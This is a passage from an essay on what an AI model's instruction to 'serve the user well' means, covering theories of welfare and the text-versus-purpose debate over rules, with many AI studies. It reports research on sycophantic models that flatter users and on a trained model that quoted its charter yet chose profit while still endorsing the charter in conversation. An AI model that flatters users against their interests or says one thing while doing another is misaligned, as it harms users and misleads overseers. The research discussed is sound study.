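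Parfit's objection to simple desire theories is especially relevant to AI companions. He imagines a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, we have a reason to become addicted. Desire theorists can reply that desires about one's life as a whole count for more, and most people would rather not be addicts. But then a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and knows nothing of other lives is best off staying there simply because he wants to. To avoid this, some theorists count only the desires of people who know the facts, which resembles Gabriel's step from revealed to informed preferences. The standard objection to this version is John Rawls's example of a brilliant, fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass.

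Naturalness gives none of these three theories a clear advantage. Hedonism seems simpler than an objective list, which looks like a string of items joined by "or" and takes longer to define with every item added. But pleasure may not be a single thing either, since there may be no one feeling common to eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo. Hedonists can answer that colours also differ greatly and are all still colours. Some defenders of lists, called perfectionists, hold that everything on the list is there because it develops human nature.

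Even the division into three is controversial. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader classification. Many social scientists think a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that this view is indistinguishable from a desire theory about life as a whole. If the life satisfaction view is correct, welfare is a kind of satisfaction, but with one's life rather than with an assistant's latest answer.

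The three theories may be rival accounts of one property, just as chemists can have rival accounts of what an acid is. "Welfare" would then refer to whichever property the right theory describes, and the company's instruction would have a definite meaning even if nobody knows what it requires. Alternatively, the word may be like "heavier than" before Newton, with several properties it could refer to and nothing that makes one of them the right one. A later section discusses whether a special moral property could settle this. In either case, the assistant has to decide what to tell the dying man.

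### Do satisfaction and welfare come apart in practice?

Two sets of experiments suggest that the choice between the two readings matters, at least in personal conversations, because pleasing people does not reliably make their lives better.

Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when an AI model tries to form a relationship with its users. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to a model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtract to make it colder. They used it to create five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from one that used humour and talked about its own feelings to one that was cold and formal. They then asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions, to either emotional topics or debates about government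 policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

People who discussed emotional topics reported their mood before and after each conversation. Mood was 2.53 percentage points higher after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. This benefit shrank by about 0.12 points with each session. The researchers also measured everyone's psychosocial health before and after the month. Emotional health did not differ between the two kinds of model, and the small difference in social health could easily be due to chance. The estimates are precise enough to make a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely.

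Users of the warmer models became more attached to them. When the week's conversations ended, they reported more sadness, by 6 points out of 100, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Across all the models, 23 per cent of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one.

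If a warm manner cheers people up a little and does no harm, it serves both their satisfaction and their welfare, so this doesn't yet show a conflict between the two. The choice of topic shows one more clearly. People who discussed emotional matters liked the model 3.9 points more at first than people who argued about policy, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. An assistant optimized to please users in the first week would have encouraged the topic that was worse for them.

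Satisfaction also depends on when one measures it. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because they had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. An assistant that aimed at users' approval after a month would have less reason to be warm than one that aimed at their approval today. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can therefore bring the two readings' recommendations closer together, though satisfaction and welfare are still different things.

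The other experiments concern sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to affirm the user's views and compared it with a neutral version that presented several perspectives. Some studies added a version that challenged the user.

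In the last study, 500 people described a personal problem and talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

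The longest study had 1,364 participants. A control group used no AI, and the rest discussed personal topics with one of the three versions in twelve sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or dropping a friend. Users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the study, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being.

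Whether these people were worse off depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would look at their emotional well-being and see no loss. Someone who counts good relationships as part of welfare may see a small loss, though satisfaction with one's social life is only a rough guide to how good it is. The two studies also had different participants, so nobody has shown that the people who preferred the sycophantic version were the ones whose social lives suffered.

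The experiments make it likely that an assistant would act differently under the two readings. An assistant that aims at satisfaction has a reason to agree with most users about their personal problems, while one that aims at welfare has a reason to be careful. But no experiment on users can show which reading the company meant. A hotel that tells its staff to keep guests happy may mean exactly that, and its manager might keep the instruction even after learning that guests would sleep better without the free cocktails. The relevant evidence would be about the company, such as whether it would still call the sycophantic conversations good service once it knew their effects.

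### Should assistants aim at welfare?

Several groups of researchers argued in 2026 that AI models should aim at welfare, whatever their current instructions are. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that developers train models on people's judgements of single responses. This works well for code or summaries, which people can judge at once, but people now also bring models their relationships and difficult decisions. Suppose a user keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Judging any single answer would not reveal the problem. We trust mentors and therapists partly because they will tell us what we don't want to hear.

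Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, drawing on the example of systems that recommend videos and posts. The designers of those systems first aimed for clicks, and then for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the platform. This measure can improve while users become addicted. A company that aims for subscription renewals instead of immediate approval may therefore be no closer to serving users' welfare.

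The main objection to aiming at users' welfare is paternalism, since an assistant may override people's wishes to serve somebody else's idea of what is good for them. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing. They answer the objection by distinguishing "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them live up to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. Anderson and colleagues likewise want developers to offer a well-being mode that users can choose, question and overrule, but they concede that some paternalism remains because defaults and labels still steer people.

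Part of the objection confuses what is good for someone with what others may do about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can have very demanding views about what makes a life good and still oppose all interference in other people's lives. The company could mean welfare and also forbid the assistant to overrule anyone. The assistant would then tell the user what is wrong with the business plan, which doesn't stop the user from going ahead, and help with the loan application if the user still wants to apply.

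Consent is less helpful when a user's wishes conflict. Suppose somebody chooses the well-being mode in January because they are tired of flattery. One night in March they write, "Please just tell me it will be fine." If the assistant complies, it goes back to satisfaction just when the mode was supposed to make a difference. If it refuses, it puts the user's January choice above their March request. A rule that users can always overrule the assistant favours the March request, which is safer but gives up some of what the user wanted in January.

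An opt-in mode also helps only those who choose it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their last study that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, since most people preferred sycophancy even after trying the alternatives. But those people chose after three short exchanges with each version, and nobody had told them about the effects of sycophancy. People might choose differently if they could see from the label which version was likely to be better for them in a year's time.

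## Does a rule cover what its words say or what its purpose requires?

An instruction can have two sensible readings even when everyone agrees on its aim, because the words people choose rarely match the aim exactly. They usually cover some cases that make no difference to the aim and miss others that do.

Legal philosophers discuss this problem using a rule that bans vehicles from a public park, an example from a 1957 lecture by H. L. A. Hart. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that a word like "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, since otherwise nobody could use it to communicate a rule. Cars belong to the core. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes fall in a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases. The word doesn't settle these, so a judge has to decide them, partly by considering what the law ought to be.

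The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that words don't settle the core either. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Neighbours who consider it an eyesore object that the rule bans vehicles. Fuller held that we can't tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for. We seem to apply it to ordinary cars without asking only because cars are both noisy and dangerous, so we would exclude them whether the rule was meant for quiet or for safety.

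Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that people would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle without hesitation. This makes it a clear case, not another borderline one that Hart could easily have accepted. If there is still doubt about whether the rule covers it, the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle even the clear cases.

Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations, which seems intended to stop people from spending the night on the benches. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Fuller asks whether a judge who let the passenger go and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly expects us to answer no.

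*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) defines textualism as determining a law's meaning primarily from its written text, and purposivism as interpreting it by its goals and legislative context. Textualists argue that people can plan around words they can look up, and can agree on a wording even when they disagree about its purpose. Purposivists answer that following a rule's words is pointless when doing so serves none of the rule's purposes. These arguments concern how officials should treat rules in general, and they don't show what the author of a particular sign meant by it.

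### Two uniform rules

Suppose the purpose of the park rule is safety. On the text reading, the rule bans vehicles. On the purpose reading, it bans anything that endangers people walking in the park. The text reading therefore bans the memorial truck and allows a loose bull, while the purpose reading does the reverse. Neither reading contains a date or an arbitrary exception, and someone could apply either one consistently forever.

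Naturalness does not consistently favour text or purpose. If a restaurant bans dogs so that diners can eat in peace, the text is probably the more natural reading, because dogs are a biological species, while the things that disturb diners have little else in common. But if a hospital ward bans visitors with a cough to keep out infections, the purpose is probably the more natural reading, because people cough for many unrelated reasons. It would be strange to turn away a guide dog because dogs are a species, or to admit a feverish visitor who isn't coughing because coughs have many causes.

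A textualist could object that the two readings of the park rule don't fit usage equally well, because English speakers call a truck in a museum a vehicle, although it endangers nobody, and don't call a bull one. This shows that "vehicle" doesn't mean "thing that endangers walkers", but somebody can know exactly what the word means and still wonder whether the memorial would break the rule. Fuller similarly complains that Hart concentrates on single words, when judges usually have to interpret a sentence, a paragraph or more. The relevant usage for the whole rule is how people have applied it so far. If the park keeper has only turned away cars and motorbikes, that usage fits both readings.

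### How general is the purpose?

Purposivists have to say what a rule's purpose is, which can be as uncertain as the rule itself. Fuller mentions two possible purposes for the park rule, quiet and safety. A parked ice cream van with a loudspeaker is noisy but safe, while an electric car is quiet but can run someone over. The memorial truck threatens neither quiet nor safety. But if the purpose is to keep the park pleasant to look at, both the purpose and the text support the neighbours who call the truck an eyesore.

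The same purpose can also be stated more or less generally. The table lists four purposes a restaurant owner could have for putting up a "No dogs" sign.

| Purpose | A noisy monkey | A couple having a loud quarrel | The best customer's noisy dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop dogs from disturbing diners | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| To stop pets from disturbing diners | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
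| To stop anything from disturbing diners | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| To keep the restaurant profitable | Probably banned | Probably banned | Perhaps allowed |

The owner may well have had all four purposes, since each of the first three serves the one below it. None of them is gerrymandered, and none is clearly more natural than the others, just as neither "dalmatians" nor "dogs" was clearly more natural in the earlier sofa example. The most general purpose leaves very little of the rule, because if waiters may do whatever is good for business, the owner didn't need to put up a sign about dogs.

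Sometimes stating a rule's purpose more generally reverses the result. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle contested terms, treats the question of whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under the park rule as a typical hard case for courts. Suppose the ambulance has to drive across the grass to reach someone having a heart attack. If the rule's purpose is to protect visitors from traffic, the ambulance is the sort of thing it should keep out, but if the purpose is to protect visitors' lives, the rule should let the ambulance in.

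The right purpose might be what the author originally intended, what people now use the rule for, or what it would be morally best for the rule to achieve. Legal scholars disagree about how to choose, and Almeida, Knobe and colleagues (2022), in *Purposes in Law and in Life*, argue that how people ordinarily attribute purposes is relevant to the choice. Current use can exclude a purpose that nobody pursues any more, but it is less helpful for choosing between levels. If the waiters have only ever used the sign to turn away noisy dogs, their practice fits all four purposes in the table.

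### Two literal readings

Textualists don't have to choose a purpose, but they may have to choose between two literal readings. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that adds a prison sentence for anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. The added sentence was five years for an ordinary gun and thirty for a machine gun or a gun with a silencer. John Angus Smith offered an undercover officer a small automatic gun in exchange for two ounces of cocaine. He argued that he hadn't used the gun, because he hadn't fired it, threatened anyone with it or relied on it for protection. The indictment mentioned only using the gun, so the court didn't consider whether he had carried it.

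The court ruled against Smith by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, cited dictionaries that define "use" as "to employ" or "to convert to one's service". Smith had employed his gun to get cocaine, and the words "as a weapon" do not appear in the law. She added that a neighbouring provision refers to guns "used" in offences such as illegal sales, where the gun is merchandise.

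Justice Antonin Scalia replied that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's cane on display in the hall. He accepted that one *can* say Smith used his gun to get cocaine, just as one can say somebody used a gun to scratch his head, but argued that "uses a firearm" ordinarily means using it as a weapon. A witness who had once sold an old rifle to a collector wouldn't commit perjury by denying that he had ever used a firearm.

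O'Connor and Scalia both claimed to give the words their ordinary meaning, and each reading is uniform. O'Connor's covers using a gun for anything that furthers the drug crime, while Scalia's covers only using it as a weapon. O'Connor's has the shorter definition because it leaves out "as a weapon", but the cases under Scalia's have more in common, so naturalness doesn't clearly favour either reading.

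Naturalness does count against a third reading, which Scalia accused the majority of adopting, that "uses a firearm" means "uses it as a weapon or for trade". Scalia objected that the phrase can't mean this in English. The reading also looks somewhat arbitrary, since nothing in the phrase explains why it would cover these two uses and leave out others, such as breaking a window with the handle. O'Connor could answer that the neighbouring provision supplies a reason, because it covers both weapons and merchandise.

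As O'Connor described the law's purpose, it favoured the broad reading. Guns make drug deals more dangerous, and a gun offered as payment can instantly become a weapon. Scalia objected that judges shouldn't stretch language to make a law more effective than Congress had made it. So purpose can settle the choice between two literal readings, but only for someone already willing to consult it. Scalia also relied on the tie-breaking principle that doubts about a criminal law should benefit the defendant, which a later section covers.

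The justices disagreed in the same way about "carries". According to Oyez, a website about the Supreme Court, they ruled five to four that people carry a gun if they knowingly take it along in a vehicle, even in a locked glove compartment or the boot. The dissenting justices thought "carries" meant keeping the gun ready to use as a weapon.

### What people and language models do

Hart and Fuller relied on intuitions about their examples that they expected a wider audience to share, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence*, but they did not ask anyone else. Researchers have since tested whether people do share these intuitions. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran such a test on people and AI models in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*.

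The study used four rules, each with a stated purpose: no dogs in the restaurant, no vehicles in the park, no shoes inside and no shooting wild animals. Each rule had four cases, which covered every combination of breaking or not breaking the text and defeating or not defeating the purpose. One set of cases came from an earlier experiment, and a second set was written to match it. These are the cases for the restaurant rule, which was meant to stop pets from disturbing customers.

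| Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Original case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | Bill brings his naughty monkey | Paula brings her squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with his friend Lara |

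Each of the 115 participants in the final sample read all sixteen original cases or all sixteen new ones, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person "broke the rule". In the first study, Nunes and colleagues also ran Llama 3.2 90b, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o 240 times each. These models are now old, but their training data ended before the new cases appeared online, so they couldn't have memorised people's answers to them.

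Both text and purpose affected the ratings of people and of all four models. For people, breaking the text raised agreement by 3.08 points in the original cases and by 2.78 points in the new ones. This difference was small, but Nunes and colleagues had not expected one. The effect of text was also smaller in the new cases for all four models, ranging from 2.62 to 3.54 points, compared with 3.08 to 4.2 in the original cases. The effect of purpose on the models' ratings was larger in the new cases.

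Nunes and colleagues take this shared shift as a sign that the models have learnt the concept of a rule, because the models reacted to something in the new cases that the researchers hadn't noticed. This is reasonable, though nobody has identified what the models and people were reacting to. The shift also suggests that the balance between text and purpose isn't fixed. Replacing a guide dog with a service dog and a monkey with a parrot, along with similar changes to the other rules, was enough to alter it.

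In the later studies, newer models (Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash) rated the same cases under four sets of standing instructions, with the rating scale sometimes reversed. Both text and purpose affected every model in every variation, and text again mattered less in the new cases. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91. The new cases were online by then, so this study is better evidence that the results don't depend on the wording of the prompt than that the models hadn't memorised the cases.

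In the earlier experiment on time pressure, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's text than people who had to answer within 4 seconds. Nunes and colleagues gave eight models the same reminders about time, though these did not change how long the models had. The reminders had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama. They changed the other six models' responses, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same way as people.

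Another way to give models more time is to let them reason longer before they answer. The last study did this with five models (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B), which brought the total to 13. Most of them judged the cases no differently at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell by about an eighth between low and high effort. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high.

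Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models mostly apply the concept of a rule fluently, without having to work it out. The result is also consistent with a fixed habit that reasoning doesn't correct. In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, the discussion tended to be about the rule's text even when only its purpose was defeated. Purpose rarely came up, although it did affect the answers.

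### One concept or two?

Since both text and purpose affect people's judgements, pure textualism and pure purposivism are both poor descriptions of how people ordinarily judge that someone has broken a rule. There are several ways to explain this. Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023), in *Rule is a dual character concept*, start from the finding that when someone blamelessly violates a rule's text, about half of people say that the rule was violated and the rest say it wasn't. They consider three explanations:

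- **Pragmatic.** Saying that Derek broke the rule suggests that he deserves blame. People may avoid saying it for that reason, even if they think it is literally true.
- **Mixed character.** The concept of a rule combines text and purpose into one criterion, much as a school might combine an exam and coursework into one mark.
- **Dual character.** The concept has two separate criteria, one descriptive and one normative, and each is enough for one sense of the word. "Scientist" works like this. Someone who runs experiments all day without caring whether the results are true is a scientist in one sense but not in another.

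The half-and-half split doesn't show which explanation is right. It could arise on the mixed view if people weigh text and purpose differently or disagree about how high the combined mark must be, or on the dual view if some people answer in one sense and some in the other. A simpler possibility is that some people have a purely textual concept and others a purely purposive one. In that case, the people who say that Derek broke the rule should also say that brand new shoes break the rule against shoes, and that a noisy monkey doesn't break the rule against dogs. Each of Nunes and colleagues' participants judged all four rules, so their published data could help test this.

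Sentences that combine both answers are better evidence. "In one sense Derek broke the rule, but in another sense he didn't" should sound fine if there are two senses. On the mixed view it should sound odd, just as it would be odd to say that a student with a single combined mark passed in one sense and failed in another. Almeida and colleagues report that "rule" behaves differently from some mixed concepts on a linguistic test. They also report results that don't fit the pragmatic explanation, and three further studies that support the dual view. The dual view is therefore the best supported of the three, though other mixed concepts might behave more like "rule" than the ones they tested.

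Another test would be to ask whether Derek *technically* broke the rule. If there are two senses, "technically" should select the descriptive one, so whether his dog disturbs anyone should hardly matter. It should still matter if there is only one combined criterion.

If "breaking a rule" has two senses, the phrase is ambiguous in the way "bat" is, and naturalness doesn't help us choose between them. If text and purpose form one criterion, the guide dog case is more like that of an applicant who lives 45 kilometres from an office that won't interview people who live "far" away. Someone would have to decide how much is enough to count as breaking the rule. *A dual character theory of law* (2024) applies the two-sense view to law itself and suggests that unjust statutes are laws in one sense but not in another.

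### What average judgements leave open

Even if we knew exactly how much weight people give to text and purpose on average, that might not settle whether Derek broke the rule. Suppose a case that breaks neither text nor purpose scores 1 on the seven-point scale, breaking the text adds 3 points, and defeating the purpose adds 2. These numbers are made up, but they are roughly the size that Nunes and colleagues found. Joe's unruly dog then scores 6, Bill's monkey 3 and Derek's guide dog 4, the middle of the scale. Text matters more than purpose overall, but the average reader neither agrees nor disagrees that Derek broke the rule.

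An average of 4 can also mean either that everyone chose 4 because they were unsure, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7 because they were sure of opposite answers. Models can therefore match people's average without matching their disagreement. In the first study, people's ratings of a case had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with about 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, even after Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the models to bring their variation as close to people's as possible.

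Two models can both be sensitive to text and purpose and still treat Derek quite differently. In the time-pressure study, when the models were told to reflect for 15 seconds, Claude 3 Opus counted 98 per cent of cases that broke only the rule's text as violations, and Gemini Pro counted 70 per cent. For cases that defeated only the rule's purpose, Claude 3 Opus counted 24 per cent as violations and Gemini Pro 49 per cent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models judging compliance with rules also differ in whether they favour broad or narrow readings by default, which the next section discusses.

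The average reading of a rule also depends on who is reading it. *Breaking Rules* (Almeida, 2020) reviews experiments with thousands of people in several countries and finds that lawyers lean towards a rule's text and laypeople towards its purpose. Laypeople's judgements vary considerably between cultures, while lawyers' are similar across them. A bank might reasonably expect its assistant to read its lending rules as a lawyer would, but a parent who asks an assistant to enforce house rules probably wouldn't expect that.

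Even if everybody agreed about Derek, their agreement would only cover a restaurant whose owner wanted to stop pets from disturbing customers. Another owner may have put up the same sign because a cook is severely allergic to dogs. A quiet guide dog would then violate both the sign's text and its purpose, while the monkey would violate neither.

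## How do language models choose between two natural readings?

A language model that receives an instruction has to produce some output, even if only a question to the user. If naturalness and usage don't settle what the instruction means, the dispositions the model acquired in training still determine how it responds.

Forcing a model to choose can make its preference look stronger than it is. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values from a list that included truthfulness and privacy. Tests of this kind usually force the model to pick one. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This doesn't prove that the models were evenly balanced, because "Depends" may just be a sensible reply to an abstract question, but a forced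 choice would have hidden it if they were.

### Ambiguous examples

Any set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's preferences among those rules are called its inductive bias. To measure it, researchers train a model on examples that two rules fit equally well, then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. The company that told its assistant to "serve the user well" has accidentally set up a similar experiment. The exchanges the company has praised so far fit both satisfaction and welfare, but the two readings give different answers for the user with the bad business plan.

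*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to RoBERTa, an early language model, using 20 sentence-sorting tasks. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", while sentences in the second class had neither feature. The model could therefore learn a rule about grammar or a rule about the order of two words. Each test sentence had one feature without the other.

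The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words of ordinary text, and compared them with the published version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Versions trained on fairly little text could already recognise the grammatical features, but still tended to sort ambiguous examples by the superficial ones. The researchers hoped the models would prefer the grammatical reading, but only the published version did so with any regularity.

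GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave it sixteen examples whose labels fit two different features. In one test, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about films, while those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants. When GPT-3 then had to label reviews such as a positive one of a restaurant, it mostly went by whether the review was positive. It also mostly went by this rather than by whether the review ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop. With comments that were either toxic or harmless, it showed no clear preference between toxicity and features such as length.

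These preferences depended on training. Given pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to go by shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions went by how the sentences were logically related. The preferences were also hard to override. Averaged over all the tasks, the instruction-trained version used the less usual feature in 30.5 per cent of test cases, and in only 54.7 per cent when explicitly instructed to use it. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, but when two readings tie, they have no explicit instruction about which one to choose.

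More recent models have preferences that are even harder to connect with naturalness. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), the examples fitted both a rule about shape and a rule about colour. People usually assume the rule is about shape. The models' choices varied with whether they got pictures or descriptions, and with which feature a description mentioned first, and the direction of the effect differed from model to model. Writing "red and square" instead of "square and red" doesn't make colour a more natural choice than shape.

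### Following the charter or making a profit

In the experiment closest to the company's problem, the two readings are different aims. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models act as dispatchers choosing one of five ships for a trading run. The researchers first trained one copy of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learnt the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship.

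On new cases where the charter and profit favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Naturalness can't explain this difference, because both copies had learnt the job from ambiguous examples that fitted both aims, and each aim was as natural for one copy as for the other. The copies differed in the documents they had read before learning the job.

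The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite aim, the first copy followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. Yet in conversation, the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a company can't rely on asking its assistant which reading it follows.

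The training method also mattered. Baines and colleagues trained versions of another model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts instead of showing it finished examples. The versions that did not reason in writing all came to favour profit by a small majority, whatever they had read earlier. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship.

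A model's reading of an unchanged instruction can also change when its developer updates the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models met 41.1 per cent of the requirements left out of a prompt almost without fail. But performance on unstated requirements was nearly twice as likely to get worse after an update as performance on stated ones.

### Five judges and 56 rules

Developers increasingly write down general principles for their models and use other models to judge whether a reply complies. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues measured how often such judges disagree. They adapted 56 rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", from a set that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged replies from real conversations,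 one rule at a time. The researchers compared all 56 rules on 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations in the test set.

Their measure of disagreement is entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of judges who give the verdict y. If three judges say that a reply complies and two say that it doesn't, then

H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971.

When five judges choose between two verdicts, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0 and a four-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.722. The most divided they can be is three to two.

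For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One of the two requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. The recipe breaks the rule if every reply must express this desire, but complies if the rule only forbids replies that express some other desire. Both readings are natural. The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity, but most everyday requests also have little to do with humanity's benefit.

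The researchers also tested whether the models favour one reading by default. Each judge decided first without guidance, then after being told to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and then after being told to read it broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the unguided verdict. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but not on every rule. Broad readings dominated entirely for a rule about minimising existential risks, while most models read a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly.

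One way to reduce disagreement is to tell the judges how to read a rule. Luxi He and colleagues tried twelve strategies, most of them adapted from principles that courts use to interpret statutes, on the five rules that divided the judges most. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Greater agreement doesn't show which strategy is right, because all five judges could agree on one verdict when told to read narrowly and on the opposite verdict when told to read broadly.

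Another remedy is to rewrite the rule. The researchers tested this on five other rules, using a second model to suggest small wording changes. A single judge applied each of the twelve strategies in turn, so the entropy measures disagreement between strategies instead of between models. The table paraphrases three of the results.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
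| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Don't infringe anyone's privacy, reputation or property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first two revisions turn a demand for respect into a ban on violations, so the pancake recipe now clearly complies. The rule-maker may have meant the other reading. The researchers accept that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule-maker intended. Low entropy doesn't even show that a rule is useful, since a rule that every reply must contain at least one word would have an entropy of zero.

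### Ambiguity, conflict and mistakes

Judges can also disagree because two clear rules conflict. Luxi He and colleagues avoided this by testing each rule alone. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) created conflicts by drawing random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and having AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers gave over 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each response favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially.

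Zhang and colleagues then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Three models acted as judges, and the majority decided. All five models broke the specification in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least. They take this as a sign of faults in the specification. If five quite different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could have followed them.

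That is a reasonable suspicion, but difficult requests could cause both disagreement and failure even under a perfect specification. The result also depends on the judges, who agreed only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the 9.7 per cent rises to 49.4 per cent.

The researchers read the flagged cases and found both conflict and ambiguity. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and avoid giving dangerous help. When a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, these principles conflict, and the model breaks one of them whether it helps or refuses. Naturalness can't resolve this conflict because it ranks the possible meanings of words, not principles, so the specification has to rank the principles itself.

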